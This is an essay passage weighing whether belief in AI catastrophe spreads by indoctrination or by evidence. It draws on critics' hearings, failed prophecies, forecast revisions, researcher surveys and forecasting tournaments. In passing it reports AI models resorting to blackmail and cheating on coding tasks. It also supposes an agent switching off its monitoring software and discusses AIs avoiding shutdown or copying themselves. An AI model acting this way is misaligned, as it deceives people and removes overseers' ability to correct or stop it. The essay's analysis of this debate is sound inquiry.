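The philosopher Helen Longino proposed a test for a community's debates in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990). She argued that individual scientists can't rid themselves of bias, so their shared conclusions are only as objective as the criticism they give each other. To pass her test, a community needs public places where critics can publish, and its members' opinions must change over time in response to the criticism. Members also need shared standards that critics can appeal to, and they must judge an argument by its quality, regardless of the rank or wealth of the person making it.

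Uptake, meaning whether criticism changes members' minds, is hard to assess. A forum whose users upvoted every objection but never changed their minds would look open and still fail this test. But a community that happens to be right shouldn't change its mind much either, and outsiders can find it hard to distinguish from a stubborn one.

Yudkowsky set a standard for his own readers in several essays from late 2007. "Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult" argues that groups with good causes and bad ones alike slide into cultishness unless somebody keeps working against it, and that calling the cause "rationality" doesn't help. He thought people should ask how cultish a group is rather than whether it is a cult. "Guardians of Ayn Rand" uses the novelist's circle as a warning, because its members praised reason and independence but expelled people who disagreed with her. "Lonely Dissent" says that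 joining a rebellion is easy compared with being the first to disagree, which feels like coming to school in a clown suit.

Writing such essays doesn't prove that anyone follows them. But members have little reason to call a test of how they treat dissent unfair, since such a test comes from their own founding text.

### Whether critics get a hearing

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained on LessWrong why he would not recommend giving money to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argued that the institute had neglected the difference between an agent, which acts in the world, and a tool such as Google Maps, which plans a route that the user then drives. He thought its disaster scenario needed more assumptions than its staff admitted. He also said they had achieved little that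 outsiders could check and had poor grounds for thinking themselves unusually rational.

Readers' votes made this attack one of the most popular posts on the site. Yudkowsky replied that a tool can be as dangerous as an agent if it produces plans too complicated for people to check. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, conceded many of the complaints about how it had been run and went to work for GiveWell three years later.

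In a 2016 post, "Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About", Karnofsky wrote that he had assumed AI experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned, but stopped believing such reasons existed as he got to know them. The foundation he ran gave the institute $500,000 that year, though it still stated strong reservations about the institute's research.

Defenders of the community can say that it answered its best critic and persuaded him, but a skeptic can point out that by early 2017 Karnofsky shared a house with two AI safety researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister. He now works at Anthropic, which the Amodeis helped to found. His own explanation may well be true, but his case fits both indoctrination and independent agreement well.

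Later critics have also found an audience. In March 2023 the researcher Quintin Pope posted a point-by-point rebuttal of a Yudkowsky interview on LessWrong, and it too scored very highly. The same month another member, pleased that Robin Hanson had updated his skeptical case, looked for Pinker's latest views. The resulting post, *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI (Feb 2023)* (2023), presents a Harvard Gazette interview along with a summary by ChatGPT. When Aaronson, who doesn't accept the orthodox scenario, spent a year at OpenAI, Rationalists scolded him, asking how he could defend the company's existence. But when he asked whether they would rather he stopped working on safety there, they told him they loved that he was doing it.

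Critics can get a hearing in the community without getting an answer. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) attacks Yudkowsky and Soares's book for its lack of empirical evidence. When a user reposted the essay on the EA Forum, one commenter replied that Yudkowsky had "unsurprisingly" anticipated this kind of demand in the *Sequences*, and gave a link. This is close to what Lifton meant by a thought-terminating cliché. Another commenter did answer the criticism, arguing that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so the case for expecting it has to be partly logical. A third thought essays like this one were needed because so many people on the forum believe the book.

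### What disagreement costs

Pope and Hanson didn't depend on anyone in the community for a living. People who do depend on it give a less flattering account.

"Democratising Risk", a December 2021 paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk, criticised their field for resting on a narrow set of techno-utopian values. In a post on the EA Forum, they said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, and that some senior colleagues had urged them not to publish it for fear of losing funders. They had not found criticism welcome, although effective altruists say it is. Readers voted the post up, which confirms that the forum was open to criticism but did not restore the relationships they had lost.

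In January 2023, about ten effective altruists anonymously published a long critique called "Doing EA Better" because they were worried about their careers. Even if their fear was exaggerated, people who expect to be penalized for dissent will keep quiet, and the rest of the community then overestimates how much everyone agrees.

Jessica Taylor's account, posted on LessWrong in October 2021, raises more concern about indoctrination. Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and had a psychotic breakdown soon afterwards. She described researchers who kept their work secret even from each other. She also said people had discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive, because they thought honest public discussion might bring it sooner. Hundreds of comments followed, and some people who had been there disputed her account.

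If Taylor's report is accurate, the belief in danger was the reason for closing the discussion. Someone who thinks that information could help kill everyone has a respectable motive for secrecy, as a virologist might. Whatever the motive, secrecy undermines Longino's norms, because people can't criticise an estimate they haven't seen. AI safety researchers now publish their timelines regularly, so the secrecy about timelines, at least, didn't last.

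Skeptics inside the community can therefore speak, and are often applauded for it, provided they don't need a grant from the people they criticise. Yudkowsky treats cultishness as a matter of degree, and by that measure the community has a fair amount of it.

### How far the advocates disagree

Alexander puts the chance that AI ends humanity somewhere between 20% and 33%, and Yudkowsky and Soares put it at 95% or more if companies carry on as they are. Expressed as odds, Alexander's range is 1 to 4 up to 1 to 2, while 95% is 19 to 1, which is between 38 and 76 times as high. Moving Alexander to 95% would take four or five independent judges, each right 70% of the time, all saying that AI will end humanity.

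Alexander and Yudkowsky disagree about how much AIs will help with alignment research before they are able to take over. Alexander wrote in a 2023 essay that humans may get useful help from AIs at this stage, while Yudkowsky expects little from it. Christiano, who also takes the danger seriously, published a list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky in 2022. He complained that Yudkowsky's confident assertions went well beyond what his arguments supported.

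*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* revived these quarrels in September 2025. Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk, objected that the book's case depends on an AI becoming vastly more capable very quickly, but the book hardly argues that this will happen. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, had hoped for an argument that took account of recent AI research, and was disappointed. Alexander liked much of the book, but not its long story about an AI called Sable, which depends heavily on a sudden technical advance. Whether the jump in ability is sudden is one of the main things that separates a 20% chance of disaster from a 95% chance, so the disagreement is substantial, though a critic may call it a quarrel among believers because all three think AI could be catastrophic.

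Agreement on instrumental convergence, the closest thing the community has to a shared creed, has also weakened in at least one important case. Alex Turner, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, led a 2021 paper that proved a version of it. For example, a robot might have to choose between two doors, one leading to a single room and the other to three. If each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the robot's goal, it will take the second door three times out of four, because that door leaves more options open. If the single room stands for being switched off, most goals give the robot a reason to avoid it.

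Turner still accepts the theorem, his best-known result, but he has clearly changed his mind about what it shows. In March 2024 he wrote that it describes perfectly optimal agents, that training doesn't produce such agents, and that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the paper so that it would stop misleading people. He published the post, "Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong", on the community's own forum, where the people who cite the result could read it.

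*AI #45*, an issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter from the start of 2024, reports that as many estimates of P(doom) fell in 2023 as rose. If people in the community were merely stoking each other's fears, most estimates should have risen that year, when GPT-4 was released and Hinton left Google. It would help to know whose estimates these were, since people with little stake in the community can change theirs freely.

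### Festinger's flying saucers

Admitting that the world did not end when predicted is harder than changing one's mind about a theorem. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, has shaped most people's idea of how believers react when a prophecy fails. They wrote about Dorothy Martin, a woman living near Chicago who said that beings on another planet had told her a flood would come on 21 December 1954 and a flying saucer would rescue the faithful.

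The researchers sent observers to join the group in secret. According to the book, no saucer came, and before dawn Martin received a new message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had avoided publicity now telephoned newspapers and looked for converts. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two conflicting beliefs. In his view, winning over other people eased that discomfort by making members feel less foolish.

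In 2025 Thomas Kelly published "Debunking 'When Prophecy Fails'", using long-sealed archival papers. Kelly found that the group had been seeking converts well before the predicted date. After it passed, Martin recanted, the group broke up and the recruiting stopped. The researchers also interfered heavily. They invented psychic messages, and Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had helped bring about the events of the climactic night. Kelly concludes that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it.

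Martin kept claiming to receive messages from space for decades and founded another group, so people can drop a prediction and still trust its source. But the case no longer supports the confident rule that believers become more fervent when proved wrong. Critics who expect AI risk advocates to double down after a missed date need evidence of how those advocates react. A rise in the group's average fervour wouldn't show that individual members had become more fervent, because the doubters may have left.

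Yudkowsky provides some of that evidence. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, collected Yudkowsky's early forecasts in a 2022 post that urged effective altruists to defer to Yudkowsky less. Two of them were badly wrong. In 1999, as a very young man, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to wipe out humanity by about 2010 unless something intervened. A couple of years later, he thought his own small institute might build a transformative AI, probably around 2008 or 2010.

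Yudkowsky disowned his failed predictions rather than reinterpreting them as secretly fulfilled. He tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of another person with the same name. That is a real repudiation, but it is also rather convenient, because he still has the habit of being sure that a disaster is coming, first from nanotechnology and now from AI. Garfinkel argued that readers should count the failed predictions when deciding how far to trust Yudkowsky's certainty now.

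Yudkowsky did better in a later contest. In early 2022, he and Christiano recorded their chances that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano said less than 8% and Yudkowsky said more than 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by about two to one, so he deserves some credit, but neither man thought a gold medal was likely.

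### Whether anything could refute the doom case

Yudkowsky and Soares make few predictions of that kind in their book, and Barnett and colleagues think this is its main flaw. Barnett and colleagues have money at stake, because they founded Mechanize, a start-up, to automate work. They also have pride at stake, since they begin by saying that their critics accuse them of destroying the world.

The book's core argument is that present training methods will give AIs preferences very different from ours. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to natural selection, which "trained" humans to reproduce, though nobody could have predicted from this that humans would love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues say the chapter that argues for it consists largely of a conversation between two aliens and a story about an AI called Mink, with practically no research on actual models. They ask only that the theory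 make some prediction about the weaker systems that would come before a hostile superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares distrust the evidence from weaker systems because companies train chatbots over and over until they sound friendly. They argue that a chatbot's friendliness is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with more power. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same about anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but we eat the cookies unless we have evidence of a plot.

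The comparison is unfair to Yudkowsky and Soares, because we trust the colleague after knowing many other humans, and nobody spent months adjusting his brain to make him act friendly. But it does show that they are inconsistent. They count friendly behaviour as almost no evidence, yet they aren't equally strict about unfriendly behaviour. An online appendix to the book lists cases that supposedly reveal "alien drives", such as a model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler".

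Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this is distinctly human, pointing out that Hitler was a real person. They are partly right, but their own "human drives" theory is just as hard to refute, because humans have done nearly everything. If a company catches an AI agent switching off the software that monitors it, one side will attribute this to an alien goal, and the other will compare it to an employee cutting corners. The incident can't count against either view unless its proponents said beforehand which kinds of misbehaviour they did not expect.

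A commenter on the repost thought the question of alien preferences was a distraction, because humans already want different things from one another and a single human who became superintelligent would be dangerous too. This makes the risk argument stronger, but it gives up the claim that Yudkowsky and Soares were trying to prove.

The two sides disagree about something that people could observe. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers can test their ideas only while an AI is too weak to kill us, and that the ideas must then work the first time on one that is strong enough to. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in between, when AIs will be like Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. During that period, they say, people can see things go wrong and fix them. They credit this sort of repair with making GPT-5 far easier to control than GPT-1. If AIs spend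 years at this stage, and repairs made early in it keep working later, the case for near-certain doom will be much weaker.

Waiting to see whether humanity survives is a poor test by comparison, because nobody could check the result if it didn't, and survival would be only weak evidence for the skeptics. Suppose an advocate gives a 30% chance of catastrophe in the next ten years and a skeptic gives 3%. The advocate therefore gives a 70% chance of ten safe years and the skeptic 97%, so if those years do pass safely, the odds shift towards the skeptic's estimate by a factor of only 1.4.

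Barnett and colleagues call the book's method closer to theology than to science because it relies on parables and long chains of reasoning about ideal, all-powerful beings. The criticism has some merit as a description of the book. It is a strong objection to an estimate like 95%, but a much weaker one to people who give 10% or 20% and say which events would change their minds.

### How "AI 2027" moved its dates

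"AI 2027", the forecast that Alexander co-wrote, made dozens of predictions that anyone can check. Pinker pointed out in November 2026 that the year in the title was about six weeks away. He correctly quoted the forecasters as saying that 2027 was their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". A median is the date by which someone thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. A modal year can easily be less than 20% likely, so if the event doesn't happen in 2027, the forecast could still be reasonable even though the title would look wrong.

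When AI 2027 came out in April 2025, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved his median estimate to 2028. That June, a critic who writes as titotal published a LessWrong post criticizing the model behind the forecast's dates. One version of the model assumed that the length of tasks AI could handle would double after a few months, and that each later doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, an infinite number of doublings takes only fifty months in total. The model therefore predicts unlimited ability within about four years, almost regardless of how able AI is at the start. Eli Lifland, the co-author responsible for much of the modelling, thanked titotal and corrected some of the mistakes.

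In December 2025 the team published a new model that put the full automation of programming several years later than the old one. They said most of the delay came from changing their assumptions about how much AI would speed up research before then. Early in 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025 and found that the measurable ones had come true at about 65% of the forecast pace. A few months later, after AI had improved faster than they expected, they moved their dates earlier by about a year and a half.

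People who predict the end of the world and then change the date usually move it later. These forecasters moved theirs in both directions and published their reasons, and part of the correction came from a hostile stranger whose argument they accepted. They did well on this test, but it only covers their dates. Whether programmers keep their jobs until 2029 doesn't change how likely it is that an AI would want to kill everyone in 2030, and they have no comparable way to test that claim.

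### The skeptics' record

Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, says that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. Many of the predictions were wrong, but some, such as Hinton's old estimate of 30 to 50 years, were wrong because AI improved sooner than the forecaster expected. A poor record on timing is a reason to widen the range of predicted dates to include both earlier and later ones.

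Skeptics' predictions need the same scrutiny. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked the claims of Zitron, one of the most widely cited skeptics, against company accounts. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow and were pushing AI into everything out of desperation. Meta's revenue rose from $165 billion in 2024 to $201 billion in 2025, and in the first half of 2026 it was up another 30%. Luu found Zitron's reasoning as bad as the result, because it relied on a doubtful estimate of Facebook's user numbers that wouldn't have supported the conclusion even if it had been accurate. Luu had earlier found that well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, were generally wrong too. Zitron's mistakes are about business, however, and Meta's financial success isn't evidence that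 AI will kill people.

Pinker's predictions matter more here because he accuses the advocates of losing touch with reality. Alexander says that at each stage of the GPT series, Pinker seemed to find it implausible that AI would get any more intelligent. Alexander cites statements by Pinker from 2019 (around the time of GPT-2), 2022 and 2023. The later two are more careful than Alexander suggests, which is a reason not to take Alexander's summary of the first on trust.

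The 2022 statement comes from *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (Aaronson, 2022), an exchange on Aaronson's blog about whether ever larger language models could eventually do all the intellectual work that people do. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had collected silly mistakes by GPT-3 and its predecessor, which couldn't reliably say how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and add one. Alexander predicted that each new model would avoid the blunders of the last. Pinker wrote, "Perhaps, though I doubt it", because he thought that even enormous amounts of text could at best make up for the lack of a model of the world.

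His doubt was misplaced, since GPT-4 could count the trophies. Alexander notes that an OpenAI model a little beyond GPT-6 has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Pinker also said in 2022 that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs except to show that it could. People now use its successors for both every day.

Alexander treats the 2023 statement less fairly. He quotes Pinker as saying of ChatGPT, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". The full sentence in the Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023) is "I doubt it will improve exponentially, but it will improve." The missing words contradict the charge that Pinker expected no progress. Pinker was still wrong about the pace. METR, which tests AI models, found in 2025 that the length of the tasks the models could complete had been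 doubling about every seven months, which is exponential improvement.

In the same interview, Pinker said he had feared that his lecture on the failures of AI would be obsolete that year. He was relieved when ChatGPT couldn't determine whether Mabel, alive at nine in the morning and at five in the afternoon, was alive at noon, a question today's models can answer. He predicted that human feedback would make such errors rarer without eliminating them, and that prediction has held up well. He also said that we will "probably always" have machines that beat humans at some things and not at others. That prediction is still open, though humans now do better than machines at far fewer things.

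Pinker has acknowledged some of this. He admitted in 2022 that large models had refuted his intuitions about what such a network could do, and in 2023 that he wouldn't have guessed a system like ChatGPT could write as it does. But he had already protected his larger view from such evidence. He wrote in 2022 that even if the new models avoided every blunder on the list, this would not show that they were approaching general intelligence, because he considered the idea meaningless. A critic of Yudkowsky would recognise this defence, since no feat by a machine can count against someone who says that general intelligence doesn't exist and that the only alternative to "better and better gadgets" is omniscience.

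Pinker's long answer to Alexander in November 2026 seems to keep the theory he held in 2022, judging by Robbins, who gives him a point for calling intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir. Pinker was wrong about trophies and Mabel, but that doesn't refute his separate argument about the motives of machines. It does weaken his complaint that the advocates are the ones cut off from real AI, because Alexander, not Pinker, was right about what real AI would soon be able to do.

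Few people enjoy this kind of audit. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson writes that anyone who forecasts something strange can expect ridicule from people who are calmly certain and cite the whole existing order of the world as proof that the forecast is wrong. He keeps regretting his own predictions and wonders whether he should refuse to make any.

In his September letter to Alexander, Pinker said that he too values bets, as long as they concern verifiable predictions. Nobody could collect winnings after human extinction, so such bets would have to be about the steps before it, such as the year an AI company first runs without human programmers. A commenter on the Mechanize essay has a standing offer to bet up to $10,000 against anyone who thinks advanced AI is coming soon.

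## Whether people outside the community reach the same view

Fear of AI isn't rare outside the Rationalist and effective altruist community, though it should be if people learn it only from members. But most outsiders hold a milder version of it, and the most famous of them had encountered the community's arguments before they became alarmed.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control, an idea he borrowed from Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which he cited. The people in the novel have destroyed their machines for fear that they would evolve to rule them. On BBC radio the same year, Turing suggested that people might keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, though he thought we would still feel humbled as a species.

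Wiener's worry in 1960 was different. He thought a machine could be dangerous if it worked faster than its makers could follow, even if it never became more intelligent than them. He compared the danger to "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a couple wish for two hundred pounds and receive it as compensation for their son's death. One of his examples was a program by the engineer Arthur Samuel that had learned to play draughts better than Samuel did. Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out what people put into it. Pinker's objection about goals is therefore about as old as the worry, and both predate the Berkeley community.

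In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so its successors would soon leave us far behind. He called such a machine the last invention we need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He opened his paper by saying that human survival depended on building one early, but by 1998 he suspected that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction".

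These three were not fully independent of one another, since Good had broken codes with Turing during the war and Turing had read Butler. Advocates also remember them because they worried. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and he was cheerful about it. A fair count would include Simon, Arthur Samuel and the many pioneers who never raised the subject. Still, none of the three can have got the idea from Yudkowsky, whose work on self-improving machines builds on Good's.

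### Hinton, Bengio and Russell

It is harder to find living scientists who began to worry about AI without the community's influence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote the standard textbook on AI with Peter Norvig. The first edition, published in 1995 when Yudkowsky was a teenager, had a short section called "What If We Do Succeed?" But Russell says in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the section reached no firm conclusions, and that he became convinced of the problem's importance only by about 2013. By then the textbook's third edition had cited Yudkowsky on how to design a friendly AI. So Russell raised the question independently, but he knew some of the community's answer before he settled on his own.

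Hinton had heard the argument by 2015, when he talked at a meeting in London with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* had put the community's case to a wide audience. The New Yorker reported that Hinton expected no superintelligent machine before 2070 and thought governments would use AI to terrorise people. He also remarked that less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He kept building neural networks for another eight years. By his own account, the technology changed his mind in 2023. He had assumed that networks would improve by becoming more like brains, but came to suspect that digital ones already had an advantage, because a thousand copies of a model can each learn something different and then share it all.

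Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, warmly endorsed *Human Compatible*. In 2019 he also joined a public debate on Facebook about instrumental convergence. But he began to warn of catastrophe only in 2023, after he concluded from ChatGPT that human-level AI might be five to twenty years away.

In all three cases, exposure to the community's ideas came before agreement with them. But hearing the argument wasn't enough to alarm Hinton in 2015 or Bengio in 2019. Both changed their minds when the models improved, as we would expect if they were responding to evidence rather than to their friends. Hinton also added a reason of his own, which he wouldn't have done if he were only copying the community's view.

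LeCun's view is a problem for this account. He had worked with both men, took part in the same 2019 debate and saw the same models, yet *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* notes that he still puts the chance of catastrophe below 1%. Three people with much the same training and evidence split two to one, so the evidence doesn't persuade everyone who is competent to judge it.

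### What AI researchers answer in surveys

The views of a few famous people don't show what the field thinks. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the largest attempt to find out. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published the year before at six leading AI conferences and journals. They offered $50 and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views about AI risk wouldn't be especially likely to reply. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered.

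The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. Other respondents, chosen at random, answered a version that added "within the next 100 years", and their median was also 5%.

A third group estimated the chance that human *inability to control* advanced AI would cause the same outcome. That is only one way AI advances could cause it, so the chance can't be higher than for the first question. Yet the median answer was higher, at 10%, probably because naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. The dates are similarly odd. The respondents as a group gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116. Grace and colleagues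 can't fully explain that gap, and they warn that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting.

The form of a question can double the answer. Respondents who were asked how many years it would take for machines to have an even chance of outperforming people at every task gave a combined answer of 17 years. Others were asked how likely this was by certain fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. When answers depend this much on how the question is asked, the difference between 5% and 10% means little, and it is more informative that the answers aren't close to zero.

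Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of those who answered the survey gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. The response rate was low, but even if everyone who didn't answer thinks there is no risk, that would still be about 6% of the people contacted, or more than a thousand published researchers. Some of them have no doubt read LessWrong, but it would be surprising if most got their view from a community of that size.

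The regional differences don't suggest that the belief spread from California either. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10%, against 5% for those from North America and Europe. The median was 5% in both universities and companies. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, is based in Berkeley and grew out of Yudkowsky's institute, so a critic may suspect that the questions were slanted. But it's hard to see how slanted questions would produce the difference between continents.

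On the other hand, the researchers don't share much of the doctrine. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. They rated "take actions to attain power", the trait closest to instrumental convergence, as the least likely of eleven traits that some AI systems might have by 2043. More than half said that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, a result Pinker could cite in his support. Yet 54% called the problem of machines that do what we ask and not what we want very important or among the most important in the field, and 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

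Their worry also changed little after the events that moved Hinton and Bengio. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes an earlier survey in which the median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5%, the same as in 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, researchers moved up by thirteen years their forecast of when machines would outperform people at every task, but the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. If better models were strong evidence of danger, we would expect that share to rise. Perhaps many respondents write 5% when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

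Selection can distort an average far more than anything in these surveys seems to have done. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the opinions of people who attended an event at Harvard on the subject. Before it began, their median answer to nearly the same question was in the 40% to 60% range. The slightly different wording and the advances in AI since the surveys may explain some of the difference, but the main reason is probably that people who weren't worried were less likely to attend.

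### Familiarity with the arguments

Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, and those who had thought little about it gave 5%. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field looked into this more closely by emailing 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers. About 10% replied, and the least worried among them knew the fewest safety concepts. The abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well and 63% had at most heard the name.

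The idea is more widespread than the term. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 3.35 and safety researchers 3.71, which is not a large difference. People who have barely heard the term can't be repeating it, but they may have got the idea from *The Terminator*, so their agreement doesn't prove that they reasoned their way to it.

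The two groups disagree about whether we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. Academics averaged 2.93 on this question and safety researchers 1.29. Most outsiders who expect such drives apparently also expect people to cope with them. The safety researchers' averages come from ten people at most, many of them from the fellowship that supported the survey, but the gap is wide enough to take seriously.

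Field suspects that much skepticism comes from not knowing the literature, which would mean that the arguments persuade people who read them. Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. It is also just as consistent with beliefs affecting familiarity, since people who are already worried soon pick up the vocabulary and unconvinced readers stop early.

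An experiment within the survey could in principle have distinguished between the two interpretations. Field randomly assigned each person one of four texts. Three were warnings about powerful technology, including a passage by Russell on AI, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. If the arguments persuade anyone who reads them, people who read Russell should have changed their views more than people who read the magazine article. No text had a statistically significant effect. But each took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people, about 22 per text, continued past that stage of the survey, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

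The most concerned participants knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning. This small result gives some support to Pinker's complaint that the advocates have lost touch with real AI, though the complaint doesn't fit Hinton or Bengio.

### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, had time to discuss threats including AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and to reconsider their views. They first forecast alone, then in teams, and then with access to other teams' reasons.

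Forecasts about distant dates such as 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the forecasters, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say and gave prizes for persuasive explanations. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Forecasters on the website Metaculus are closer to the experts. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, updated 2026) reports that they put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI. However, Metaculus is popular with Rationalists, so its forecasts are hardly an outside opinion.

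The tournament's experts were not all outsiders either. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The gap between the two groups' forecasts might reflect the experts' knowledge or their social ties.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other, although everyone had an incentive to share their best arguments. They think this would be puzzling if people were weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already believe, and do so more freely when the result can't embarrass them in their lifetime. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. The same people overestimated how worried everyone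 else was.

That last finding is probably the best experimental evidence for Pinker's side. Someone who mostly talks to worried people will naturally overestimate how common the worry is. But the explanation applies to the skeptics as well, since they can't be proved wrong before 2100 either, unless a catastrophe happens first.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven worriers

Several readers thought the tournament had been a poor test. People had dozens of questions to discuss, some barely took part, and many superforecasters may never have heard a good case for AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the smaller project that the institute ran in response in April and May 2023. The institute chose eleven skeptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people worried about AI, whom it found through Open Philanthropy and the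 wider effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy also paid for the project.

For eight weeks the two groups argued on a private forum and in video calls, where each person had to summarise an opponent's views. The skeptics read *The Most Important Century*, Karnofsky's series of essays on AI, and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on all this, and the median worrier spent 31.

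| Question | Median skeptic | Median worrier |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (first estimate) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, eight weeks later | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI causes the deaths of over 60% of humanity by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI surpasses human thinking in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
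| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The worriers' odds of catastrophe were about 330 times the skeptics' odds at the start and still about 210 times as high at the end. The discussion achieved less than this narrowing suggests. Six of the worriers lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI seriously after GPT-4, which they could have learned without the discussion.

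More surprisingly, the same table shows that the skeptics were slightly more confident than the worriers that machines will outthink people this century. The skeptics also thought it fairly likely that AI will eventually do terrible harm, but they expected this to take centuries longer than the worriers did. They doubted that even a hostile AI could kill everyone, including people in remote places. One skeptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Few people in either group would have shared Pinker's doubt that "general intelligence" means anything.

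The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer. One of the best candidates was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics would worry more if a group found this, and the worriers would worry less if none did. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap.

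### Why eighty hours changed so little

Exposure to the arguments for AI risk is not enough to turn people into advocates. A critic who thinks the case works like a spell would expect it to work on people who spend eighty hours with it. Cegłowski's robed visitors needed only one hour. The skeptics read the community's own texts, talked to some of its best advocates, and raised their median estimate by two hundredths of a percentage point. Five became a little more worried and four a little less, excluding one who had corrected a typing error.

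A more careful critic can accept this and still argue that indoctrination is at work, because friends, status and a job in the field might persuade people when essays can't. The skeptics were paid by the hour and had none of these at stake. The institute had also picked them because they had already considered the question and given a low estimate, so they were unlikely to change their minds. A test on people without an opinion might have gone differently.

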